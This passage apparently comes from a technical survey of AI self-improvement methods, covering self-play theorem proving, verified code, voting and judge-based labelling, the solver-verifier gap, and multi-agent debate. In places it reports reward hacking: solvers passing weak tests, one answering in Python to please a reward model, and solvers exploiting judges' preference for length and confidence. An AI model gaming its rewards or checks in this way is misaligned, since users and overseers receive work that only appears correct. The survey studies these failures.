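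Chen and Li (2026) make the strongest mathematical case for continued growth in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network that links related ones, and let the proposer move at random from proved theorems to their neighbours. If the network is well connected and the solver learns reliably from what it has proved, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. But this counts every theorem equally, including minor variations on known ones. Chen and Li recognise that real proposers drift into artificially complicated statements, and they suggest a way to steer the proposer towards more diverse statements.

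Diversity would prevent a proposer from repeating itself, but a varied collection of theorems can still be dull. Mathematicians value a result because it explains something, connects distant subjects or shortens other proofs. A system could try to measure whether a theorem shortens other proofs, for instance by checking how often later proofs use it. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes another loop that writes and proves its own conjectures, and it also leaves "deeper and more insightful" statements to future work.

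### Programs that come with proofs

Formal proof can also make self-play on programming more reliable. Programmers usually test code on a few examples, and a solver can learn to pass the tests without doing the task. If the only test of a program for recognising prime numbers is the number 3, a program that returns yes only for 3 will pass.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced tests with Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes the program and enough of a proof for Verus to confirm that the program meets the specification. Verus may reject a correct program if the proof is incomplete, but it shouldn't accept an incorrect program.

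The solver had 3 billion weights, and the loop started with existing specifications translated from human-written problems. In each round, the solver made ten attempts at every specification, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on one accepted solution per problem. The proposer's weights never changed. It read twelve problems, labelled from easy to impossible according to how the solver had done on them, and wrote new ones at a requested level. It controlled the level only roughly. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

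The trained solver succeeded on 65.6% of single attempts at the 274 problems it started from, compared with 34.5% for a model trained only on verified solutions to those problems. The solver also did better than that model on two other sets of problems, with success rates of 25.3% versus 11.0% on a set of 78 and 16.2% versus 11.0% on the other.

Verification was essential. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its answers, right or wrong, it scored 31.8% on the starting problems, compared with 65.6% when it trained only on verified answers. It would have done slightly better than 31.8% with no new problems. Feedback between rounds also helped. With 1,000 new problems in total, the solver scored 21.0% if the proposer wrote them all at once and 42.3% if it wrote them over five rounds.

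The gains were still growing when the experiments stopped, though each further gain took more resources. Increasing the number of new problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the score on the starting problems from 59.5% to 74.3% and on the second set from 21.8% to 32.0%, while the score on the third set stayed at about 14%. Wilf and colleagues designed the study as a proof of concept, and the main experiment took about a day on eight graphics processors. That was too short to reveal the kind of decay that Bailey and colleagues saw only after millions of attempts.

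Even a perfect check is only as good as the specification it checks against. One specification in the study is for a program that finds the largest number in a list. It requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, and also to appear in the list. If the proposer left out the second condition, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would pass. Verus would be right to accept this program, because it meets the incomplete specification.

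### New ability, or old ability brought out?

These loops raise scores, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model something new or makes it reliably do what it could already do occasionally. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Training could raise the chance per attempt from 1% to 90% without enabling the model to solve any new problems. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a loop that only brings out existing ability will stop improving the model once it has brought out all of it.

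There is some reason to expect this, since a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. Training directly on hard problems therefore mostly strengthens solutions the model already finds occasionally, unless a proposer supplies easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

Most of Absolute Zero's gain seems to come from drawing out ability the models already had. The 7-billion-weight Coder model's score on one set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, although the loop had trained it only on puzzles about code. Python puzzles can teach careful step-by-step work, but the geometry and algebra must have come from earlier training. The developer of the plain Qwen2.5 model had also released a version conventionally tuned to follow instructions, which scored 46.7 on the overall average. Absolute Zero raised the plain model to 46.8. The loop needed no human-made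 examples, but it reached about the same level as conventional tuning. Zhao and colleagues write that they use self-play to "elicit" longer reasoning.

They also found that stronger starting models gained more. This would fit with the loop drawing on stored ability, though stronger models may also be better at learning new things. Liu and colleagues point to research in which models earned higher rewards by relying on memorised knowledge instead of reasoning, so we can't settle the question from a rise in benchmark scores alone.

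Wilf and colleagues report evidence for both sides. On their starting problems, a model only prompted with examples succeeded on 24.1% of single attempts, and training on verified solutions to those problems raised this to 34.5%. With ten attempts per problem, however, both solved about 63%, so training seems to have made the model more consistent without letting it solve more problems. Self-play raised the ten-attempt figure to 80.1%, which suggests that the new problems did help the model solve more. The comparison is rough because the prompted model had fifty worked examples in its prompt and the trained models had only one.

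The best evidence for new ability comes from theorem proving. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of Bailey and colleagues' theorems after about 1,200 attempts at each. Their self-play system eventually proved about 130 of these, or almost 10%. It also proved more of the full set than plain repeated sampling did, so it was doing more than giving a fixed model extra chances. The closer the solver got to proving a target, the more often it could learn from that target's stepping-stone problems. This is expected if those problems help, but it would also happen if the solver were getting better at everything.

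The figure of 130 probably overstates the difference. Bailey and colleagues chose as hard theorems the ones that a particular run had failed to prove, so a second run of the same method would probably have proved a few by luck. The self-play run was also about twice as long, although it used some of its attempts on stepping stones.

Reinforcement learning can add ability, since AlphaZero began with random weights and had none to bring out. With language models, it is harder to distinguish new ability from ability the model already had. A language model gives every possible proof some tiny probability, so any proof is already "in" the model, but only in the trivial sense that it is in a list of all possible strings. It is more useful to compare the computing power needed to find a proof through training with that needed to find it by sampling from the original model. By that standard, theorem-proving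 loops have probably added some ability. A stronger test would give the original model the same computing power on the same hard theorems, and then try both models on theorems that neither the loop nor its designer had chosen in advance.

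## Language models that grade their own answers

Interpreters and proof checkers can mark an answer only if people have found a way to state the task as code or formal logic. No such program exists for a new algebra problem written in ordinary English, or for a request to draft a resignation letter. A training loop that uses such questions has to rely on language models for marks. It can have the solver answer several times and treat the most common answer as correct, or it can have a model score each answer. Either method can produce wrong marks, and nothing inside the loop can identify them.

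### Taking the most common answer as correct

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the voting loop that Wang, Li and colleagues later ran for fifteen rounds. The proposer and the solver start as copies of one language model. The solver answers each mathematics problem ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the ten answers match that one. After brief training on this reward, the proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

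This preference for middling difficulty has a theoretical basis. Suppose a solver gets a problem right with probability *p*. By a standard measure of distance, its answers differ from those of an ideal solver by at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*β*²), where *β* is a setting of the training method. This bound is highest at *p* = ½, so the guaranteed room to learn is greatest on problems the solver gets right half the time. But R-Zero can't measure *p*, only how often the solver's answers agree with one another.

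In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop in which a single model acted as both proposer and solver, and people supplied only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer earns one point unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. Chen and colleagues did not let the proposer write the answer key, because it has the same weights as the solver and is just as likely to be wrong. They made an exception for programming, where writing a test is easier than writing a program that passes it. For each programming problem, the proposer writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes.

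Both loops raised scores. Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-weight model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to between 49 and 50 (the published tables differ slightly). Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero method, which has a perfect check but practises on code, brought the same model to 46.4. In Chen and colleagues' loop, a 3-billion-weight model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations.

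Some of this improvement had little to do with the votes. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answers, the model still reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. The format reward alone produced about 70% of the gain on equations but less than a quarter of the gain on multiplication.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, independently, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of the answers are, which has probability

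10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The three terms are the probabilities of getting exactly three, four and five right answers, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four answers are right. The vote raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the same sum gives 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, so the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to 31.7%.

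*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the answers are independent and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. By the same mathematics, it approaches zero if each answer is right less than half the time.

Training on the votes makes these changes permanent. Suppose a round of training makes each single answer as accurate as the five-vote majority was. A second vote then raises accuracy on the first question from 83.7% to 96.7% and lowers it on the second from 31.7% to 18.7%. The loop reinforces the model's usual answer to each question, whether right or wrong. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also warn that votes can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong, in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a paper on the open problems of self-play.

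Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. A model that is right 90% of the time on three quarters of its yes-or-no questions and 10% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 70%. Taking a majority vote over five answers raises that only to 74.6%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the remaining quarter.

Voting works better when a question has many possible answers. If 40% of the answers are right and the rest are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer still gets the most votes. Multiplication is probably like this, since slips in different digits give different products, which may be why the vote helped so much there. Voting works worst when one tempting misconception leads to the same wrong answer every time. Voting also ignores the reasoning behind the answers, which debate between models is meant to use.

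### R-Zero's early peak

The table shows the 4-billion-weight model over four rounds. Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which one model played both roles. They used Gemini, a Google model, to estimate how many of the labels were correct.

| Round | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, one shared model | Correct labels, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
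| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and by the fourth the model had lost part of it. Other researchers have also seen R-Zero peak early. It peaked in the fourth round of the fifteen-round run by Wang, Li and colleagues, and in the second round when another team reran it for comparison with its own system.

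The labels got worse because the problems got harder. The first round's solver answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. The proposer's reward makes the labels even worse, because it is highest for problems that split the solver's answers, and a split vote is often unreliable. The vote can also split because a problem is ambiguous rather than hard.

The label figures are rough because a model supplied them. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the marker on a different sample of problems, and got 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. The two markers' figures are 14 points apart by the third round, but both fall steeply.

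Bad labels explain only part of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its answers less varied and amplifies its biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but every model they tested eventually did.

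A model can improve even when half its labels are wrong, probably because much of the early gain comes from habits such as working step by step and finishing with a clear answer. A model can learn these habits from problems with faulty labels. Huang and colleagues also trained the same model on problems with human-made answers, and it averaged 50.6 over the seven tests, hardly better than R-Zero's average. If correct labels add so little at this stage, the vote mostly draws out ability the model already had.

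### Letting a reward model judge

Voting doesn't work for essays or advice, because two good answers are rarely identical. Developers usually score such answers with a reward model trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model that both wrote requests and answered them, while a frozen reward model scored the answers. The model was rewarded for high scores when answering, and for requests that led to low average scores when writing them. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a standard set of requests. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. Since ties were common, an unchanged model would win only about a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a large set of existing requests did about equally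 well, at 40.9%. Running self-play on the model that had trained on those requests raised its win rate to 43.1%.

With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well, whether or not the user had asked for code. To prevent such reward hacking, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, in which a frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. They found that they could then continue training "effectively, indefinitely". This means that the loop no longer degenerated into nonsense, but it does not mean that it kept improving. They say that the reward model's judgement and human knowledge of the physical world both limit how good the solver can become.

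One of their published examples shows an error that such a judge can miss. The proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver produced a warning that this might be impossible, followed by a neatly organised design that put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times. A reward model may detect such an error if it has learned the relevant physics, but the loop has no other check for it.

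Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons designed to mislead a judge with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without further guidance, the models picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. With an explicit list of criteria, they scored between 64% and 84%. These comparisons are much harder than typical ones, but training rewards a solver for exploiting exactly such weaknesses in its judge.

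### J-Zero: training the judge inside the loop

A frozen judge can't learn to recognise answers better than those it already understands. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The danger is that a judge that learns from its own verdicts will become more confident in its mistakes. Chu and colleagues try to avoid this by creating pairs of answers in which how each answer was produced suggests which is better, without relying on the judge's verdict.

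In one kind of pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same request, and the solver's answer counts as better because the solver has practised answering requests, while the proposer has practised only writing them.

The other kind compares two answers that both rely on the solver. For a request to plan a family's week in Paris, the proposer might split the task into flights, hotels, daily activities and restaurants. The solver handles each part separately, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt at the whole request, because small tasks are easier to do well.

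The judge *J* gives each answer a numerical score. For a pair with better answer *a* and worse answer *b*, training reduces

−log *σ*(*J*(*a*) − *J*(*b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The function *σ* turns the difference in scores into the probability that *a* is better. If the judge gives the combined Paris plan a score of 1 and the single-attempt plan a score of 2, the difference is −1 and the probability is 27%. Training then raises the combined plan's score and lowers the single-attempt plan's. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8.

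These labels depend on the judge more than they seem to, because the solver was trained to get high scores from the same judge. If the judge overrates long answers, the solver will learn to write long ones, and training the judge on the resulting pairs will then reinforce that bias.

Chu and colleagues checked the labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its verdicts matched 87.9% of the solver-against-proposer labels in the first round and about 66% later, as the requests got harder. They matched fewer than half of the combined-answer labels in each of the first three rounds, and only 21.1% in the first. That share rose to between 70% and 80% once the solver could handle the parts reliably. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so only about 55% of its first-round labels were right by this measure.

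Despite this weak start, the judge's accuracy on a separate test of reward models rose slightly, from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, came on pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one. This is good evidence that the loop had not simply taught the judge to favour polished answers.

### Who scored J-Zero's gain?

Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero scores an average of 8.0 points higher than R-Zero on tasks without a checker, though R-Zero was not designed for such tasks. Compared with the untrained models, J-Zero gained 11.2 points with 4 billion weights and 10.2 with 8 billion. They also tested *G-Zero*, which has no judge and instead favors answers written with the help of a hint. It gained only 1.3 and 2.1 points, respectively.

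Language models, not people, graded the answers behind these figures. Qwen3.6-27B graded two of the three main comparisons, and Gemma 4, a Google model, graded the creative writing. Neither judge was used in training, so the solver couldn't learn their particular weaknesses. But they may share weaknesses with the judge that was used, and Qwen3.6-27B belongs to the same model family as the solver.

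About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On Arena-Hard, which compares it with other models, its average win rate rose only from 1.7% to 3.5%.

The starting models were also unusually easy to improve because their developer had not yet tuned them to follow instructions. When Chu and colleagues started from a Llama model that had been tuned this way, J-Zero gained only 0.35 points on tasks without a checker. This suggests that the main runs largely taught untuned models to behave like assistants. The reward model already contained much information about how people want an assistant to behave, even though the paper's title describes the method as learning from "zero data".

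J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, the last reported. With a frozen judge, the same system did nearly as well for three rounds and then levelled off. The frozen-judge version still achieved 82% of the full system's final gain on tasks with known answers and 60% on the others, so training the judge added less than the shape of the curves might suggest. Chu and colleagues also stopped each run when benchmark scores began to fall and reported the best version before the drop. The curves therefore can't show a decline, and someone who ran the loop without benchmarks wouldn't know when to stop.

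### Why the gains approach a ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical explanation for this levelling off. A model usually does better if it writes several answers and picks one than if it writes only one, and they call this difference the solver-verifier gap. Training on the chosen answers teaches the model to produce them directly, which narrows the gap and leaves less to learn in the next round.

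They measure both abilities by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, so lower numbers are better. Let *S* be the average uncertainty of the solver's single answers, *V* that of the chosen answers, and *G* = *S* − *V* the gap. They assume that both improve at rates that depend on the gap:

d*S*/d*t* = −*α*(*kG* − *b*) and d*V*/d*t* = −*β*(*kG* − *b*).

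Here *t* is training time, *α* and *β* determine how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and *k* and *b* describe how strongly the gap drives learning. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d*G*/d*t* = −(*α* − *β*)(*kG* − *b*).

If *α* is larger than *β*, the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its distance from *b*/*k*, the size at which learning stops. A quantity that shrinks in this way follows an exponential curve. Starting from a gap *G*₀,

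*G*(*t*) = *b*/*k* + (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) · *e*^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*).

The solver's uncertainty follows the same kind of curve, from *S*₀ down to

*S*∞ = *S*₀ − (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) · *α*/(*α* − *β*).

This lowest level of uncertainty is the ceiling on the solver's ability.

Suppose the solver starts with an uncertainty of 50 and the verifier with 30. Each round lowers the solver's uncertainty by half the gap between them and the verifier's by a tenth of it. After one round they are at 40 and 28, after two at 34 and 26.8, and after three at 30.4 and 26.1. The solver's gains are 10, 6 and 3.6, each 60% of the one before, so they never total more than 25 however long the loop runs, and both uncertainties approach 25.

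The solver would stop at 30 if the verifier never improved, which is roughly the situation with J-Zero's frozen judge. If the verifier improved by a quarter of the gap each round instead of a tenth, both would reach 10.

Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on two sets of mathematics problems. The curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the problems the model had trained on also rose, from 30.3% to 45.1% for the harder set and from 73.4% to 88.5% for the easier one.

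A close fit to ten points only weakly supports a particular law, because many curves that flatten out would look much the same. The measurement also favours the theory, because the training directly lowers uncertainty about the chosen answers, so uncertainty would fall even if the model were becoming confident in wrong ones. The ceiling follows from the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier. If the two improved equally fast, the gap would never close and the gains would never shrink. If the verifier improved faster, the gains would grow, as Good's argument requires, until uncertainty reached zero and the equations stopped making sense.

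The formula also implies, strangely, that if the verifier's starting level is fixed, a solver that starts out worse ends up better, because the larger gap between the two drives more learning in both. Sun and colleagues don't derive their equations from how neural networks learn, so such predictions need separate tests.

They did test one practical consequence, that outside help should work by improving the choice of answers. They replaced some of the chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On the harder problems, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by an average of 1.2 points and a small Llama model's by 3.4. On the easier ones, where self-improvement alone brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, it made little difference or did slight harm. It mattered little whether the help came early or late.

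### When a better solver is also a better judge

The ceiling rises if practice at solving problems also improves judgement, which is most likely when both draw on the same skill. A student who learns to factor equations can also spot a false step in someone else's factoring. Similarly, J-Zero's combined answers became useful for training the judge only after the solver had learned to handle the parts.

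But when a model uses the same skill to solve a problem and to check the answer, it may be little better at checking than at solving. The usual way to check a multiplication is to multiply again, so a model that gets it wrong may well get the check wrong too. Factoring a large number is much harder than checking the factors, which takes a single multiplication, so the model hardly needs to get better at checking. Better checking is therefore most likely to raise the ceiling on self-improvement in tasks between these extremes, such as long arguments that a model can break into steps, where checking is easier than solving but still improves with practice.

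Mistakes that the solver and the judge share are harder to remove. If a model has learned, wrongly, that the pressure 100 metres underwater is 1,000 times that at sea level, it will give that figure when solving a problem and accept it when judging the answer. More practice may improve how the model reasons from the figure without providing any evidence that the figure is wrong. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

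The equations assume a fixed set of questions, so they leave out another problem, which arises when the questions get harder. The solver in R-Zero became slightly better at the problems from earlier rounds, but its votes became less accurate because the proposer kept writing harder ones. A judge can thus improve on any fixed test while becoming less accurate on the questions it has to grade in the loop. The solver's performance may then fall, as it did in R-Zero's fourth round, instead of levelling off.

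### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Yu and colleagues argue that self-play transfers poorly to tasks such as creative writing and scientific discovery. Most of the self-play research they surveyed concerns tasks that a program can check. They don't measure transfer themselves, so the best evidence comes from experiments that trained a model on one kind of task and tested it on another.

R-Zero trained the 4-billion-weight model only on mathematics, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rose from 50.6 to 55.5. Mathematics problems can't have taught it law or biology, so the training probably helped it make better use of knowledge it already had. This transfer almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues stopped filtering out problems on which the solver's answers agreed too much or too little. The average on general tests dropped to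 26.7, barely above its starting level of 26.3, while the mathematics average stayed well above its starting level, at 47.4.

J-Zero provides evidence in the other direction. Its instructions limit mathematics and logic to about one request in six. Yet in the comparison by Chu and colleagues, its 4-billion-weight solver averaged 51.2 on mathematics, ahead of R-Zero's 48.4. R-Zero improved much less on open-ended requests, by about three points with the same model. Practice in answering general requests carefully may therefore improve mathematics more than practice in mathematics improves writing, though J-Zero also ran for more rounds and had a better judge.

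Gains on one task can fail to transfer even to similar tasks. In the second experiment by Kuba and colleagues, self-play raised the win rate on one group of conversational requests from 28.7% to 46.3% but lowered it on another group, which resembles what people typically ask chatbots. They attribute the drop to the orderly style of the requests the model wrote for itself.

Yu and colleagues measured how narrow such practice can be by asking several models to write 1,000 requests each and estimating how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples to start from, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, contained the equivalent of about 12 kinds. The best way of using a pool of 175 example requests raised this to about 29. A closed loop can start with such a pool, but someone has to choose the examples, and that choice affects which tasks the solver practises.

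## Models that debate and teach one another

Conversation is the most literal form of the idea that AI systems could improve by learning only from one another. When models vote, one that detects a mistake made by four others is outvoted. In a conversation, the four could read its reasoning and change their answers.

### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure that many later experiments follow. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. The copies repeat this step for a few rounds, and a vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

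One question was how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. The second calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but not its number of emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it accepted the correct total of 595.

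The main tests used three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the six tasks.

| Task | One copy | Vote among three copies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.9 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | not tested | 73.8 |
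| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | not tested | 45.2 |

In the sixth task, chess, debate also led to stronger moves. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one, which is impossible with a vote. But accuracy in arithmetic stopped rising after about four rounds, and some groups agreed on a wrong answer and confidently said it was correct. Debate's lead over voting in school mathematics is also too small to rely on, because the test had only 100 questions.

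### Is it the talking or the voting?

When models debate and then vote, any gain in accuracy may come from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by having five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then comparing a vote on their first answers with several forms of debate. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote without debate. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

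The Qwen model's gap between debate and voting comes entirely from 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%, so debate had no advantage there either.

The earlier and more favourable results may partly reflect how researchers marked the answers. A program has to find the final answer in each response and sometimes picks out the wrong number. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to mark the Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

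They also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer some number of points, and the chance that it chooses an answer is that answer's share of the points. When it reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one point to each answer for every copy that gave that answer.

Suppose three identical copies of a model each assign 3 of 5 points to the right answer, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right. Each copy then reads all three answers and adds one point for each, bringing its total to 8. The right answer now has an average of 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 points, and 4.8/8 is still 60%. In a single debate, the share can rise to 6/8, or 75%, if all three answers are right, or fall to 3/8, or 37.5%, if all three are wrong, but the rises and falls cancel over many debates.

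The same happens with any numbers. If a copy gives the right answer a share *p* of its *A* points and then reads *n* answers, its expected new share is

(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

Voting on the first answers does help in this model, since a majority of three such copies is right 64.8% of the time. If the copies talk for one round and then vote, the figure drops slightly, to 64.2%. They have all read the same three answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the majority less accurate.

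The theorem assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it hears from, which is true when identical copies all read one another. The theorem's model also gives every answer one point, whatever the argument for it, so a sound proof and a blunder have equal influence. This removes the benefit that debate was supposed to add. The theorem shows only what happens if models treat arguments as votes, so it can't show that arguments are useless.

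The experiments suggest that small models do something close to this, or worse. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the individual Qwen copies changed by about a point or less on four benchmarks, but fell by four to nine points on arithmetic, school mathematics and formal logic, where good arguments ought to matter most.

Choi and colleagues then used the answer key to make each copy keep its answer once it was right. After five rounds, the Qwen model's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the result from voting. When they instead nudged copies towards the previous round's majority, which requires no answer key, debate improved to about 76%, no better than voting.

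Later papers look for conditions under which debate works better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting because one strongly correct response makes correct responses more likely in the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the points model but gives more weight to confident answers. The expected share of the right answer then rises from round to round, but only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. However, the copies that Du and colleagues questioned reported high confidence even in facts on which they disagreed.

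*When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that real debates can depart from the neutral pattern, but their gains depend on how many of the first proposals are right. A group that starts with no right answer can sometimes work one out, as Du and colleagues saw, but most of the benefit comes from choosing well among the answers it already has.

### Training on the debates

Talking doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever the copies work out is lost when the conversation ends. To improve from round to round, the models have to train on the results. Du and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Subramaniam, Du and colleagues tried it in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025).

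The researchers started with six copies of a model. Three served as generators, which wrote first answers, and three as critics, which revised them. The copies debated 500 existing mathematics problems, and the researchers treated the final majority answer to each problem as correct. Each generator then trained only on its own answers that matched the majority. Each critic trained on its own debates that ended in the majority answer, including some in which it had started with a different one. The trained copies debated again, and the cycle repeated. Because each copy learned from different examples, the six developed different styles.

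On competition mathematics, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scored 53.4% with debate but no training, 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. A weaker model, Mistral, went from 18.2% to 22.5% and then 28.2%. When the researchers trained a single model on the group's answers, it stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. Training specialised copies therefore extended the gains to at least five rounds, the most Subramaniam and colleagues report.

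The gains shrank after the first round. Phi-3 gained 5.4 points in the first round and an average of 1.8 per round over the next four. Mistral gained 4.3 points and then about 1.4 per round. The final scores are also for a group of six models that debate and vote, which takes far more compute to run than one model.

The training labels were majority votes and had all the weaknesses of R-Zero's, but the problems came from collections written by people. The loop therefore couldn't drift towards ambiguous questions, as it can when a model proposes the problems. This may be one reason it lasted longer.

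*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training could succeed where talk alone fails. It extends the points model by having each copy privately judge what it has read. If training makes these judgements favour the truth, even slightly, the expected share of the right answer rises in the early rounds. The proof assumes that training has this effect, so experiments have to show that it does for each kind of question.

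### When another model is an outside source

Another model can supply information if it trained on different data or has different tools. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a ship has sunk in one of eight equally likely bays, numbered 1 to 8. Model A has read a report that rules out bays 1 to 4. Model B has read one that rules out the even-numbered bays, and model C one that rules out 3, 4, 7 and 8. Each model alone has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right bay. If they share this information, all three can work out that the ship is in bay 5.

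Each model had one bit of information about the wreck, and the group had three. The other models' reports give model A new information, but they add nothing to what the group already had. By the data processing inequality, pooling can therefore bring every model up to three bits but no further. If model B can search the web, the group can learn more, but the models are then no longer learning only from one another.

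Three copies of model A would still be left with four bays however long they talked. Copies can help one another only with things they could in principle work out, where one copy may happen to take a step that another missed. Du and colleagues recorded an exchange of this kind between two different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They asked how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute if a 20-minute interruption comes 40% of the way through and the download then has to start again. ChatGPT forgot to count the whole file the second time and answered 120 minutes. Bard's answer of 100 minutes was also wrong, but its working correctly stated that the full file takes 100 minutes. ChatGPT then added 40 minutes before the interruption, 20 during it and 100 for the restarted download, and got the right answer, 160. Of 20 such problems, Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT 14, and the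 two together 17.

Different models are also useful to one another when they make different mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how much wrong answers overlap, on a scale where 0 means that mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always fall on the same questions. Repeated answers from one model scored 0.80, and answers from different models of similar accuracy scored 0.42. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from one model. The gain is small because even different models share many mistakes.

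Models share so many mistakes partly because developers train them on similar text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites measurements on 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so models may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. Giving copies of a model different roles only partly helps. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played several roles, and its mistakes as an "advocate" and as a "domain expert" had a correlation of 0.86, though its mistakes as a "skeptic" were more independent.

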